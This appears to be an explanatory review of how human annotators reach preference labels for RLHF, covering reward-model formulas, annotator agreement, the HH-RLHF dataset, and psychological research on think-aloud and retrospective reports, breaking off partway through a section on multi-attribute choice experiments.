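# Retrospective Reports and Interaction Logs as Evidence of How Annotators Reach Preference Labels

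## Preference labels and the evidence of how they are made

A preference label records a person's choice between two AI responses to the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels in large numbers because computers have no formula for measuring most of the qualities they want in a response, such as clarity, tact, and the right amount of detail. A person, however, can usually say which of two answers is better. The people who choose are called annotators. Some are paid, and others are visitors to a website.

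A preference label records which response the annotator preferred, but not how they reached that decision. To study how annotators decide, researchers have used annotators' own accounts, usually given afterwards, and logs of what they did in the interface while they worked.

### One comparison

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the task at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The annotator typed a message to a chatbot, such as a request for advice or for help with a letter, and received two responses. The annotator picked one, the conversation continued from it, and they chose again at the next turn, about four times in a typical conversation. Bai and colleagues told annotators to choose the more helpful and honest response, but mostly let them decide for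 themselves what "helpful" meant.

On Chatbot Arena, a public site now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Some projects also ask how much better the winner is, on a five- or eight-point scale. Bai and colleagues collected a strength for every preference, but they left out the comparisons with the weakest strength and gave all the others equal weight as plain choices of one response over the other.

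Winning such a comparison shows only that a response was preferred to the other one on the screen. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be right or both wrong, and one is still labeled "chosen".

### From clicks to scores

Developers use preference labels to train reward models. A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition at the end, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The developers then tune a chatbot to produce responses that get high numbers, a procedure that goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators use the same sort of label to rank finished systems. Both uses commonly rest on a formula from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

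P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the logistic function σ turns their difference into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, which predicts that annotators will pick A about 73 times in 100. Lambert notes that only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

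Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a click on A gives a loss of 0.31 and a click on B a loss of 1.31. Each click pushes the scores by one minus the probability that the reward model had assigned to it, which is 0.27 for the expected click on A and 0.73 for the surprising click on B. The click on B goes against the current scores and pushes them nearly three times as hard, whether the annotator had caught a mistake in A or hit the wrong button.

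Rankings give one score to each system rather than to each response. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes such a leaderboard, built from the votes of the site's visitors. The scores follow the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about 10 to 1, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). A difference of 1 in reward score equals about 174 Elo points.

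The formula does not show what 0.73 means for individual annotators. Perhaps 73 annotators in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B, or perhaps all 100 lean slightly towards A and any of them might pick B another time. Both groups would produce the same clicks and the same scores. Repeat votes by the same person would help distinguish these cases, but the Arena data that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analyses do not identify the voters.

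### What the click leaves out

Three annotators might all choose response B over response A. One has read both responses and looked up a claim that A got wrong. Another likes long answers, and B is longer. The third is tired and guesses. Their choices appear in the training data as three identical rows, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

These rows can do harm because the differences between them don't necessarily cancel out. Guesses tend to cancel over many pairs, although they blur everything else. A widespread preference for length doesn't cancel, and a reward model that fits such labels will give longer responses higher scores. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the interface among the things that the one number has to absorb.

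Bai and colleagues told annotators that lying isn't helpful, though they did not expect much fact-checking. They noticed that annotators often preferred responses with web links that did not work. An annotator may have tried the link, found that it was broken and liked the response anyway. Probably nobody clicked, but the labels would be the same in both cases.

### Agreement between annotators

Researchers usually check labels by giving the same pair to several annotators and counting how often their choices match. With two options, annotators who tossed coins would match about half the time, so 63% agreement is only 13 points above chance. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If both options are chosen equally often, 63% agreement becomes (0.63 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.26.

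Agreement on preference data is often near that level. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated kappas from graded preferences, rather than a simple choice of A or B, for two datasets with several annotators per pair. The kappas were 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

A low agreement figure could mean that annotators have different tastes, are unsure, or are careless. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) say it is difficult to tell which of these explains a given disagreement.

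There is decent evidence that differences in taste contribute to disagreement. Zhang and colleagues judged that factors such as wordiness, technical level and vague prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements they studied. But three of them assigned these causes by hand, so the figure depends on what an outside reader finds plausible. Annotators may also be answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could be consistent and still disagree with the other two.

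The simplest test of uncertainty is to ask the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten annotators to judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called the winner "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better", but with counts this small the gap could easily be chance. If people match their own choices only about two times in three, there is no reason to expect different people with identical tastes to agree much more often. The task was unusual, though, because annotators compared responses that used their personal details with responses that did not. The interface also let them answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches may have been changes to a tie.

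Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that some answers express no preference. An annotator who has to rate a routine greeting will click something, and the click looks like any other. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these answers from preferences that people form on the spot, based on whatever is salient. Such preferences carry some information but may change if the wording or order changes.

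Carelessness, when blatant, is the easiest of the three explanations to act on. The same memory study discarded 151 of its 972 first-round judgments for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Milder carelessness goes undetected, because an annotator who skims every response but passes the attention checks will look much like one who is truly undecided.

It matters which explanation is right, because throwing out dissenters loses real preferences if annotators differ in taste, while keeping them adds noise if they were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. High agreement does not guarantee quality either, because annotators who all reward length will agree with one another.

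### The HH-RLHF dataset

Two later studies, one of annotators' reading and one of their explanations, take their material from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preference labels that Bai and colleagues collected. The dataset, named after "helpful" and "harmless", has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness part, annotators tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and then picked the *more* harmful response, so the response they picked counts as the less preferred one.

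Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, independently audited the dataset and counted more than 200 models trained on it. They also read a sample of about 4,200 winning responses from the harmlessness part. Of these, 43.7% were harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the chatbot had failed to answer properly. Only 11.8% were good responses that refused on safety grounds or usefully explained the problem.

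Each item has a single annotator, as de Langis and colleagues point out, so nobody can measure how far the original annotators agreed with one another. Bai and colleagues spot-checked how well annotators wrote and how varied their conversations were, on the theory that interesting writers would also be good judges. They did not select annotators by agreement. When they vetted the workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. One person's fondness for bullet points could therefore affect thousands of labels.

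Bai and colleagues compared annotators' choices with those of Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 items. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. They suspected the sample was unlucky, since their reward models also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the annotators' choices did. One would expect this if single labels contain a good deal of random error that averages out in training.

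Agreement was no higher in later attempts to reproduce the labels. Annotators in the study by de Langis and colleagues matched the original label 59% of the time, and those in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) matched it 56.1% of the time. Both figures compare one set of annotators with another, so they are not strictly comparable with the 63%, and on 320 items sampling error alone is about five points either way. But all three figures are much closer to the 50% expected by chance than to full agreement, so a study that treats the HH-RLHF label as the right answer is relying on a rather unreliable standard.

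### Three records and three questions

An annotation session can leave three records: the label, the annotator's report, and the interaction log. The report may be anything from a reason ticked on a list to a long spoken account. The log is a timestamped record of scrolling, pointer movement, clicks and typing. Most datasets include only the label. De Langis and colleagues kept all three for 1,000 HH-RLHF items, recording each annotator's choice, a multiple-choice reason, and a trace of which words the annotator uncovered with the mouse while reading.

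With more records, we can ask more precise questions about what the annotator did, why they chose as they did, and whether the label is any good. These three questions need to stay separate, but they are easy to confuse. Someone might see four minutes of reading in a log and conclude that the label is sound, or read a sensible explanation and take it as proof that the annotator did the checking it describes.

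The interaction log is the natural evidence for what the annotator did, within limits, since a pointer can rest on a paragraph that the annotator isn't reading. The log doesn't record the annotator's reasons, so one has to ask the annotator, who may have forgotten them, may never have known them, or may offer whatever sounds respectable. Neither the log nor the annotator's report can settle whether the label is good, because an annotator can pick the better response for a poor reason, or read every word with care and pick the worse one. Judging the label requires a standard from outside the session, namely the instructions the annotator had and, for factual prompts, the facts.

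An invented case shows how the records can support different conclusions. The prompt asks whether cooked rice is safe to eat after a night on the kitchen counter. Response A is short and correctly says that the rice is unsafe and should be thrown away. Response B is several paragraphs long and mostly sensible, but near the end it wrongly claims that thorough reheating makes the rice safe. The annotator picks B 48 seconds after the two responses appear. When asked why, they say that B was "more accurate". The log has no record of them reading the last 40% of B.

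A food-safety reference is enough to show that the label is wrong by the standard of accuracy. It is harder to tell whether the annotator made up the reason afterwards or honestly judged B on the part they had read, and that requires checking the report more closely against the log.

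## Ways of asking annotators how they decided

Annotators' accounts of their decisions depend a good deal on when they speak and what the researcher asks. In the rice example, the annotator called response B "more accurate" after someone asked why they had picked it. If they had just talked while they read, they might never have mentioned accuracy.

In a concurrent think-aloud, the annotator says their thoughts out loud while reading and choosing. In a retrospective report, they choose in silence and then describe what they were thinking. A cued retrospective report adds a replay of the session, showing where they scrolled or pointed. The cognitive interview comes from survey research, where interviewers use it to find out how people understand a question before running the full survey. An interviewer works through a few items with the annotator, often has them think aloud, and asks follow-up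 questions such as what they took "helpful" to mean. A written rationale is a short reason for the label, which the annotator types or picks from a list. It is the only one of the five methods practical to collect with every label.

Asking annotators how they decided can change the decision, which psychologists call reactivity. The annotator's account can also be wrong, because they have forgotten part of what happened or added something that didn't. Psychologists use the word veridicality for how closely a report matches the process it describes.

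| Method | When the annotator reports | What they draw on | Reactivity | Forgetting | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent think-aloud | During the choice | Short-term memory | Slows the work; may change the choice | Slight, but people fall silent | Low if nobody asks for reasons |
| Retrospective report | Just after the choice | Short-term memory for the last moments, long-term memory for the rest | Possible if they expect to report | High | Considerable, especially with the responses back on screen |
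| Cued retrospective report | After the choice, during a replay | Long-term memory and the replay | Possible if they expect to report | Lower | Possible, since they can interpret the replay |
| Cognitive interview | During or after sample items | Memory, plus general ideas about the task | High for later items | Depends on the delay | High when questions ask for reasons |
| Written rationale | Usually just after the choice | Whatever they remember or can work out | Possible for later choices, and for this one if it comes before the click | High, since the answer is short | High |

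### Ericsson and Simon's theory

The theory behind most of this table comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), which they later expanded into a book, *Protocol Analysis*. They argued that people can report what they were paying attention to, because it passes through short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate result 315 because they have to remember it. They can't report how they got from 3 + 4 to 7, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory without any steps to notice.

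Ericsson and Simon sorted reports into levels by how much work it takes to put a thought into words. At Level 1 the thought is already in words and the person only has to voice it. At Level 2 the person must first put an image or impression into words, which takes time but shouldn't change the course of their thinking. At Level 3 the person is asked to pick out certain kinds of thought or to explain. Explaining a choice requires information that the person may not have been attending to, so they start thinking about new things. Ericsson and Simon warned that people may not have access to their reasons for much of what they do.

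Retrospective reports depend on what people remember. Right after a short task, some of the content is still in short-term memory and helps the person retrieve more. But Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item in long-term memory takes eight to ten seconds of processing, so people may not remember a passing thought. They also mix up similar items. Ericsson and Simon were particularly wary of general questions at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because people can answer from their ideas of how one ought to do the task, without recalling a single trial.

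The wording of a question matters for the same reason. If a researcher asks "Did you check the date?" about one of the responses, an annotator who thinks that good annotators check dates may say yes even if they didn't. "Did you check anything, and if so, what?" is harder to answer without remembering, although it still shows what the researcher hopes to hear. The best evidence is an unprompted mention of the date. Ericsson and Simon made this argument about subgoals in problem solving. It is a strong objection to the tick-box rationale, because an annotator can tick "accuracy" without remembering anything, and the data will not show whether they remembered.

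### Predictions for comparing two responses

Ericsson and Simon's theory, though not developed with chatbots in mind, has fairly clear implications for an annotator choosing between two chatbot responses. A thought such as "that date looks wrong" is already in words, so saying it aloud should take very little effort. A reaction to how a response looks, such as a wall of text or a neat table, has to be put into words first, which should slow the annotator down. Voicing either kind of thought should not change which response the annotator chooses.

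It is hard to read one sentence while talking about another, so annotators who think aloud will tend to slow down or go quiet as they read. The transcript may therefore contain the least speech when they are working hardest.

Practice should also make the reports less detailed. Ericsson and Simon held that well-practised steps stop passing through short-term memory, so people work faster but have less to report. An annotator who has judged thousands of pairs may know at a glance that they prefer B without knowing what about B made them prefer it. On this theory, the few people who produced most of HH-RLHF would have been among the least able to describe how they chose.

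The theory implies that retrospective reports are best collected after each pair. A two-minute comparison is already too long for short-term memory to hold, and after thirty such pairs an annotator could easily attribute a thought about one pair to another. The theory also predicts that asking "why?" before the annotator clicks can change the label. Asking afterwards can't change that label unless the annotator can go back, but it may well affect the next one.

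### Does thinking aloud change performance?

Ericsson and Simon's own review was mostly reassuring. In one of the better experiments (Karpf, 1973), 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked silently. The think-aloud group took about 50% longer but solved the same share of the problems.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) got less reassuring results in *The validity of verbal protocols*. They paid 24 students to do four kinds of problem: adding three three-digit numbers in their heads, solving five-letter anagrams, completing visual patterns from a test called Raven's matrices, and choosing between two gambles. In a typical gamble problem, students had to decide whether a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30 had the higher average payoff. The second does, at $2.32 against $2.21. Each student thought aloud on one kind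 of problem, worked silently on another, and gave retrospective reports on the remaining two.

Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14. It had no reliable effect on accuracy for anagrams or Raven's matrices. Students took longer on all four tasks, from 7% longer for addition and the matrices to 44% for anagrams. Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, addition was risky because it loads short-term memory heavily, but the gambles should have been safe. The matrices were doubtful because people have to translate the pictures into words. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell from theory alone which tasks are safe and should compare people who think aloud with people who don't.

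They offered several possible causes, including competition for mental resources, hearing one's own voice, and extra learning from reflecting on the task. For the gambles, they suspected that students were more motivated to do the tedious multiplication properly because they knew someone would hear their mistakes. If so, researchers who observe annotators may miss how they usually work, since someone who skims at home may read every word with a researcher in the room.

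*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, provides the fullest evidence that thinking aloud need not change performance. It combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who did the same task silently. The average correlation between plain think-aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People instructed to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. Every kind of reporting tended to lengthen the task.

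Fox and colleagues had far more data than Russo and colleagues, who had only six students think aloud on each kind of problem. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but that alone is a weak reason to dismiss a pattern across 94 studies. Still, effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero. Russo and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy averaged over all four tasks, because the gain on gambles and the loss on addition largely cancelled.

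Two other experiments used tasks closer to annotation, where people had to gather information and form a judgment. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* compared people who thought aloud with people who worked silently, while a computer recorded what information each person opened. Thinking aloud took longer but changed neither the accuracy of the judgments nor the amount and pattern of information opened. *Reactive effects of concurrent verbalization in person perception tasks*, however, found that when people formed impressions of others from information they requested, those who talked continuously seemed to learn and remember the early information better. Plain think-aloud looks like a modest risk for preference annotation, and it is certainly a smaller one than asking for reasons.

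Most of these tests measure reactivity by accuracy, but many preference labels have no right answer. Researchers studying annotators would therefore have to look for changes in what people choose, such as how often they pick the longer response. If silent annotators pick the longer response 60% of the time, a study needs nearly 400 judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50% among those who think aloud, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop to 55% takes about 1,500 in each condition. The real numbers would be higher because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

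### What people forget and what they add

Russo and colleagues also compared what students said immediately after each problem with what other students said while thinking aloud. During the retrospective reports, some students saw only their own answer, some saw the problem again, and some watched a replay of their eye movements over the problem.

When students could see only the answer, they forgot many of their steps. Their reports fell from 17.7 statements per problem to 4.6 on Raven's matrices, and from 10.1 to 7.6 on addition. For addition and gambles, they forgot the early steps most. On addition problems, 82% of the statements about early steps disappeared, compared with 30% of those about the last steps. An annotator reporting from memory would presumably describe how they settled on B better than what they noticed in A's opening paragraph.

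Putting the problem back on the screen led students to make more statements, but they weren't necessarily remembering more. For addition, they produced 13.3 statements, compared with the 10.1 that people had made while adding. (The article's text describes this 32% change as a drop, but its table shows a rise.) The most likely explanation is that some students did the sum again and described that. Similarly, annotators who are shown the same two responses again and asked how they chose can reread both and report a new opinion.

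Replaying eye movements brought the number of statements close to the think-aloud level or above it. For the early steps in anagrams, students made 6.0 statements with the replay, compared with 7.6 while thinking aloud and 1.2 with only the answer in view. This is encouraging for cued reports, but a count doesn't show that the statements were true. Russo and colleagues also made the test harder to interpret by asking students to explain why they had looked where they did, and they admitted that this wording encourages theorising. The comparison is also imperfect because thinking aloud is only a partial record, and the two forms without a replay had just three students per kind of problem.

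### Does giving reasons change the choice?

Explaining one's choices improves performance on some tasks. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Gagné and Smith with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from peg to peg. People who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who stated their reasons silently needed as few moves as those who spoke. The benefit therefore seems to come from finding a reason rather than saying it aloud, so a typed rationale could have the same effect as a spoken one.

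In the best-known experiment on preferences, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about something unrelated. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the control group's ratings correlated 0.55 with those of trained experts, compared with only 0.11 for the students who had given reasons.

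Wilson and Schooler thought that looking for reasons had drawn students' attention to poor criteria, which they then used to rate the jams. Someone might write about chunkiness because it is easy to describe, for example, and then mark down a jam they had enjoyed. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than controls did. Wilson and Schooler thought that rating every attribute had pulled the second group's judgments towards the middle, making the courses look more alike. Annotators do much the same thing when they have to score accuracy, tone and length before they choose.

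The jam result is weaker than its fame suggests. The MIT Press Reader points out that most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so memory may have been part of the problem. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, although that sample is too small to settle much. The students' reasons also closely matched their own ratings, which might mean that they really knew what they liked or that they wanted to look consistent.

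Agreement with experts may not be the right test, since a student who prefers a jam that experts dislike isn't obviously wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded that attitudes changed by reflection might be better informed, though they argued that people who aren't prompted to reflect often form satisfactory preferences. Whether annotators should have to give reasons depends on what the labels are for. Users don't have to justify what they like, so a company that wants to predict their preferences has a reason not to make annotators do so. Asking for reasons may help a company that wants factually correct answers, if it makes annotators check them.

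The puzzle and jam results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. The Tower of Hanoi has a correct solution and a reason for each move that people can put into words, while liking a jam involves neither. Preference annotation includes both kinds of task. Explaining a choice between two solutions to an algebra problem is probably like explaining a move in the puzzle, while explaining a choice between two poems is more like explaining a taste in jam. Requiring a rationale would therefore probably improve some labels and distort others in the same dataset.

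Having annotators write their reasons after they click may not avoid this. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, students who knew they would have to report afterwards also became more or less accurate, mostly in the same direction as those who thought aloud. An annotator who has to defend every choice could start picking the response that is easier to defend, such as the one with more facts.

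*From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 101 papers on subjective annotation and recommends that projects have annotators explain their labels, because disagreements often reflect differences in interpretation. Asking for a rationale may change the choices annotators make, so a project that follows this advice should leave the rationale off a random share of items and compare the choices.

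### Cognitive interviews in an annotation project

A study can also aim to change how annotators decide. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 11,973 online news comments labeled for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and moral outrage. Annotators judged single comments instead of comparing them, but the task involved similarly vague words.

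The project hired a small group of annotators in the United States through a staffing agency. In a 30-minute cognitive interview, each candidate worked through examples and explained their choices. The researchers called this a think-aloud, but in Ericsson and Simon's terms it was a request for explanations. It suited the purpose of finding people who could put their reasoning into words. The annotators then had three 90-minute group training sessions, weekly meetings about difficult examples, and an exit interview.

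The conversations revealed problems that the researchers couldn't explain from agreement figures. "Compassion", for example, might mean understanding someone's point of view or sharing their feelings. The researchers used annotators' comments to rewrite the definitions during training but didn't change the definitions after that, although annotators were still running into new difficulties weeks later.

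Agreement was higher than in an earlier dataset, for which crowd workers had followed a template and had no contact with the researchers. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.193 to 0.625 for curiosity and from 0.217 to 0.442 for empathy, and the average gain over five qualities was about 0.25. The gain can't be attributed to the interviews alone, since the project also differed in which annotators it hired, how it trained them and how often they met. Several annotators said that hearing how colleagues approached the comments had helped them refine their own approach. The researchers wanted this reactivity, but the same meetings would invalidate a study of how annotators decide on their own.

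### A session with one annotator

A researcher who wants to study undisturbed decisions can apply most of these findings in a session of about an hour. The annotator starts with a few practice pairs. Russo and colleagues gave their students a full training session, and in the study of impressions of people, much of the slowing caused by intermittent reports had disappeared by the second trial.

The instructions should ask annotators for their thoughts without asking for reasons: "Say whatever goes through your mind while you read and choose. You don't need to explain it to me." If the annotator goes quiet, the researcher can say "Please tell me what you are thinking", as Russo and colleagues did about once in every 50 trials. More frequent reminders might produce a fuller transcript, but they risk disturbing the decision. Annotators should label some pairs without giving any report, to provide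 a comparison group.

For a retrospective report, the annotator chooses in silence and the researcher stops them right after the click. The responses disappear from the screen, and the annotator says what they remember. The researcher starts the replay only after this account, pausing it now and then to ask "What do you remember thinking here, if anything?" This wording makes it acceptable to remember nothing. The researcher then asks about particular features, and asks "Why did you choose B?" last because anything the annotator says afterward may be an attempt to support their answer.

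The researcher then transcribes the recording and splits it into segments, each containing one idea. Continuing the invented rice case, part of the transcript might look like this:

| Segment | Said during | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "A just says throw it out." | Free recall | Content noticed |
| "It was really short." | Free recall | Length |
| "B had more in it, about storing it and so on." | Free recall | Comparison, detail |
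| "That's me scrolling, and then I stopped." | Replay | Action |
| "B was more accurate." | Answer to "why?" | Explanation, accuracy |

Russo and colleagues used broader codes, which separated what people saw from early inferences, final inferences and remarks about strategy. Two people should apply any set of codes independently and check their agreement with a coefficient such as kappa. Neither should know which response the annotator chose, because a coder who knows that the annotator chose B may interpret every remark about B as praise.

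The second column matters as much as the third. The annotator brought up length unprompted but mentioned accuracy only when asked for a reason. A simple count of this transcript would miss that difference because it would record one mention of each. Accuracy is therefore the claim to check first against the log. The annotator didn't necessarily make it up, since people leave out thoughts as well as adding them.

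## Whether people can report how they chose

An annotator who remembers every thought they had while comparing two responses may still be wrong about why they picked one, because the choice may have depended on something they never thought about, such as that response being on the right of the screen. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people know what made them choose.

### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

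Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case for doubt. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often miss things that influenced their choices and give credit to things that didn't.
2. They readily give reasons anyway, and it feels to them like looking inward.
3. Outsiders who have only heard a description of the situation give much the same reasons.
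4. So people explain their choices by drawing on common beliefs about what makes anyone choose. They do not observe the process in their own minds.

The conclusion is compatible with many explanations being correct. If a stranger hits someone in the street, the victim can correctly explain why they dislike the stranger, but anyone else who hears the story can give the same explanation.

In a well-known experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

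People also said that details had influenced them when those details had little measurable effect. In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it made the extract more moving, but average ratings of how moving the extract was differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale between the two versions.

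Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they picked many of these situations because they expected people to be wrong. The experiments therefore show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are in ordinary choices.

### Were the shoppers wrong?

The main objection to the stockings experiment is that shoppers wouldn't use position as a reason for choosing. Newell and Shanks develop this objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), crediting it to a 1978 reply by Smith and Miller. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the one before. Since the pairs are identical, the shopper ends up with the rightmost one after considering only quality. Position affected the order in which they looked, but they would be right to say that they chose by quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to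 someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where it would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced the choice.

This is a good objection to the interviewers' question, but it doesn't show that shoppers used the rule, because nobody asked them about it. The rule also can't be the whole explanation, since anyone who followed it without error would have chosen the rightmost pair, and some people chose the leftmost. Shoppers who thought their pair was better were also mistaken, whatever rule they had used.

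The distinction between direct and indirect causes matters less in annotation. If annotators tend to favour whichever response they read last, their labels are biased in a way they are unlikely to report, even if position affects their choices only indirectly.

More importantly, the stockings were identical, so anyone who named a difference in quality was wrong. Annotators choosing between two nearly identical responses are in a similar situation, so their reasons deserve particular suspicion. The experiment is much less relevant when one response contains an obvious mistake.

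An effect on a group also does not show which individuals it influenced. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, hoping that they would say "Tide". Across eight such tests, the related word pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box. But if 10% would have given the word anyway, about half of the students who gave it may not have been influenced by the word pairs, and their explanations could have been correct.

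*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings case, also distinguishes a decision process from its psychological causes. A shopper could accurately observe themselves comparing stockings without knowing what made the last pair look best. On this view, the experiment tested whether shoppers knew the causes, so sceptics were wrong to draw conclusions from it about people's awareness of the process.

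These objections don't show that hidden influences are rare. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted that the evidence for such influences is only as good as the questions used to measure awareness, but thought Newell and Shanks had understated that evidence. The claim that people sometimes miss real influences still holds, although the stockings experiment supports it less strongly than its fame suggests.

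### Do outsiders give the same reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence about outsiders came mainly from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job application from a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the application said that she was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee during the interview, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each of these five details had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the application predicted the effects from one-line descriptions.

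For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the details, and the observers' predictions correlated 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14. Readers' reports and observers' predictions correlated with each other on all four ratings, at between 0.77 and 0.99. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common beliefs, which happened to be right about intelligence.

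These correlations are less reliable than they look because each one compares group averages for only five details. With five points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could have missed moderate accuracy about likeability. Averages also hide any reader who knew that, unlike most people, she had been put off by the coffee. Smith and Miller argued that several of the sceptics' experiments used inappropriate statistical tests, and they found clear evidence that readers had access to their own mental processes when they reanalysed this one. Newell and Shanks also cite three later studies in which people's reports predicted their own responses better than observers' predictions did.

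The claim that outsiders' guesses are generally as accurate as people's own reports therefore looks false, but comparing the two is still a good test. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. They applied the same reasoning to professionals such as stockbrokers, who can describe fairly well how they weigh a company's earnings but may just be repeating what they learned in training. An annotator who says "more accurate" when the guidelines put accuracy first could likewise be repeating the guidelines.

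### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 people in the United States for each of three versions of an experiment. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, whose nine attributes were shown in a table. In two versions the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, with ratings for qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it afterwards.

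To find out how someone had really chosen, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the 100 choices. In the fullest model, the person adds up everything they care about:

V(A) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

P(choose A) = σ(β[V(A) − V(B)])

Here x₁ is home A's value on the first attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the attribute weight, which is how much that attribute counts in the person's choices. Weights run from −1 to 1 and are negative for things the person dislikes. The second line is the reward-model formula with one extra number, β, which measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value.

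People often take shortcuts. They may judge by a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or note which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. People can combine some of these shortcuts, so there are six possible methods, including the full model.

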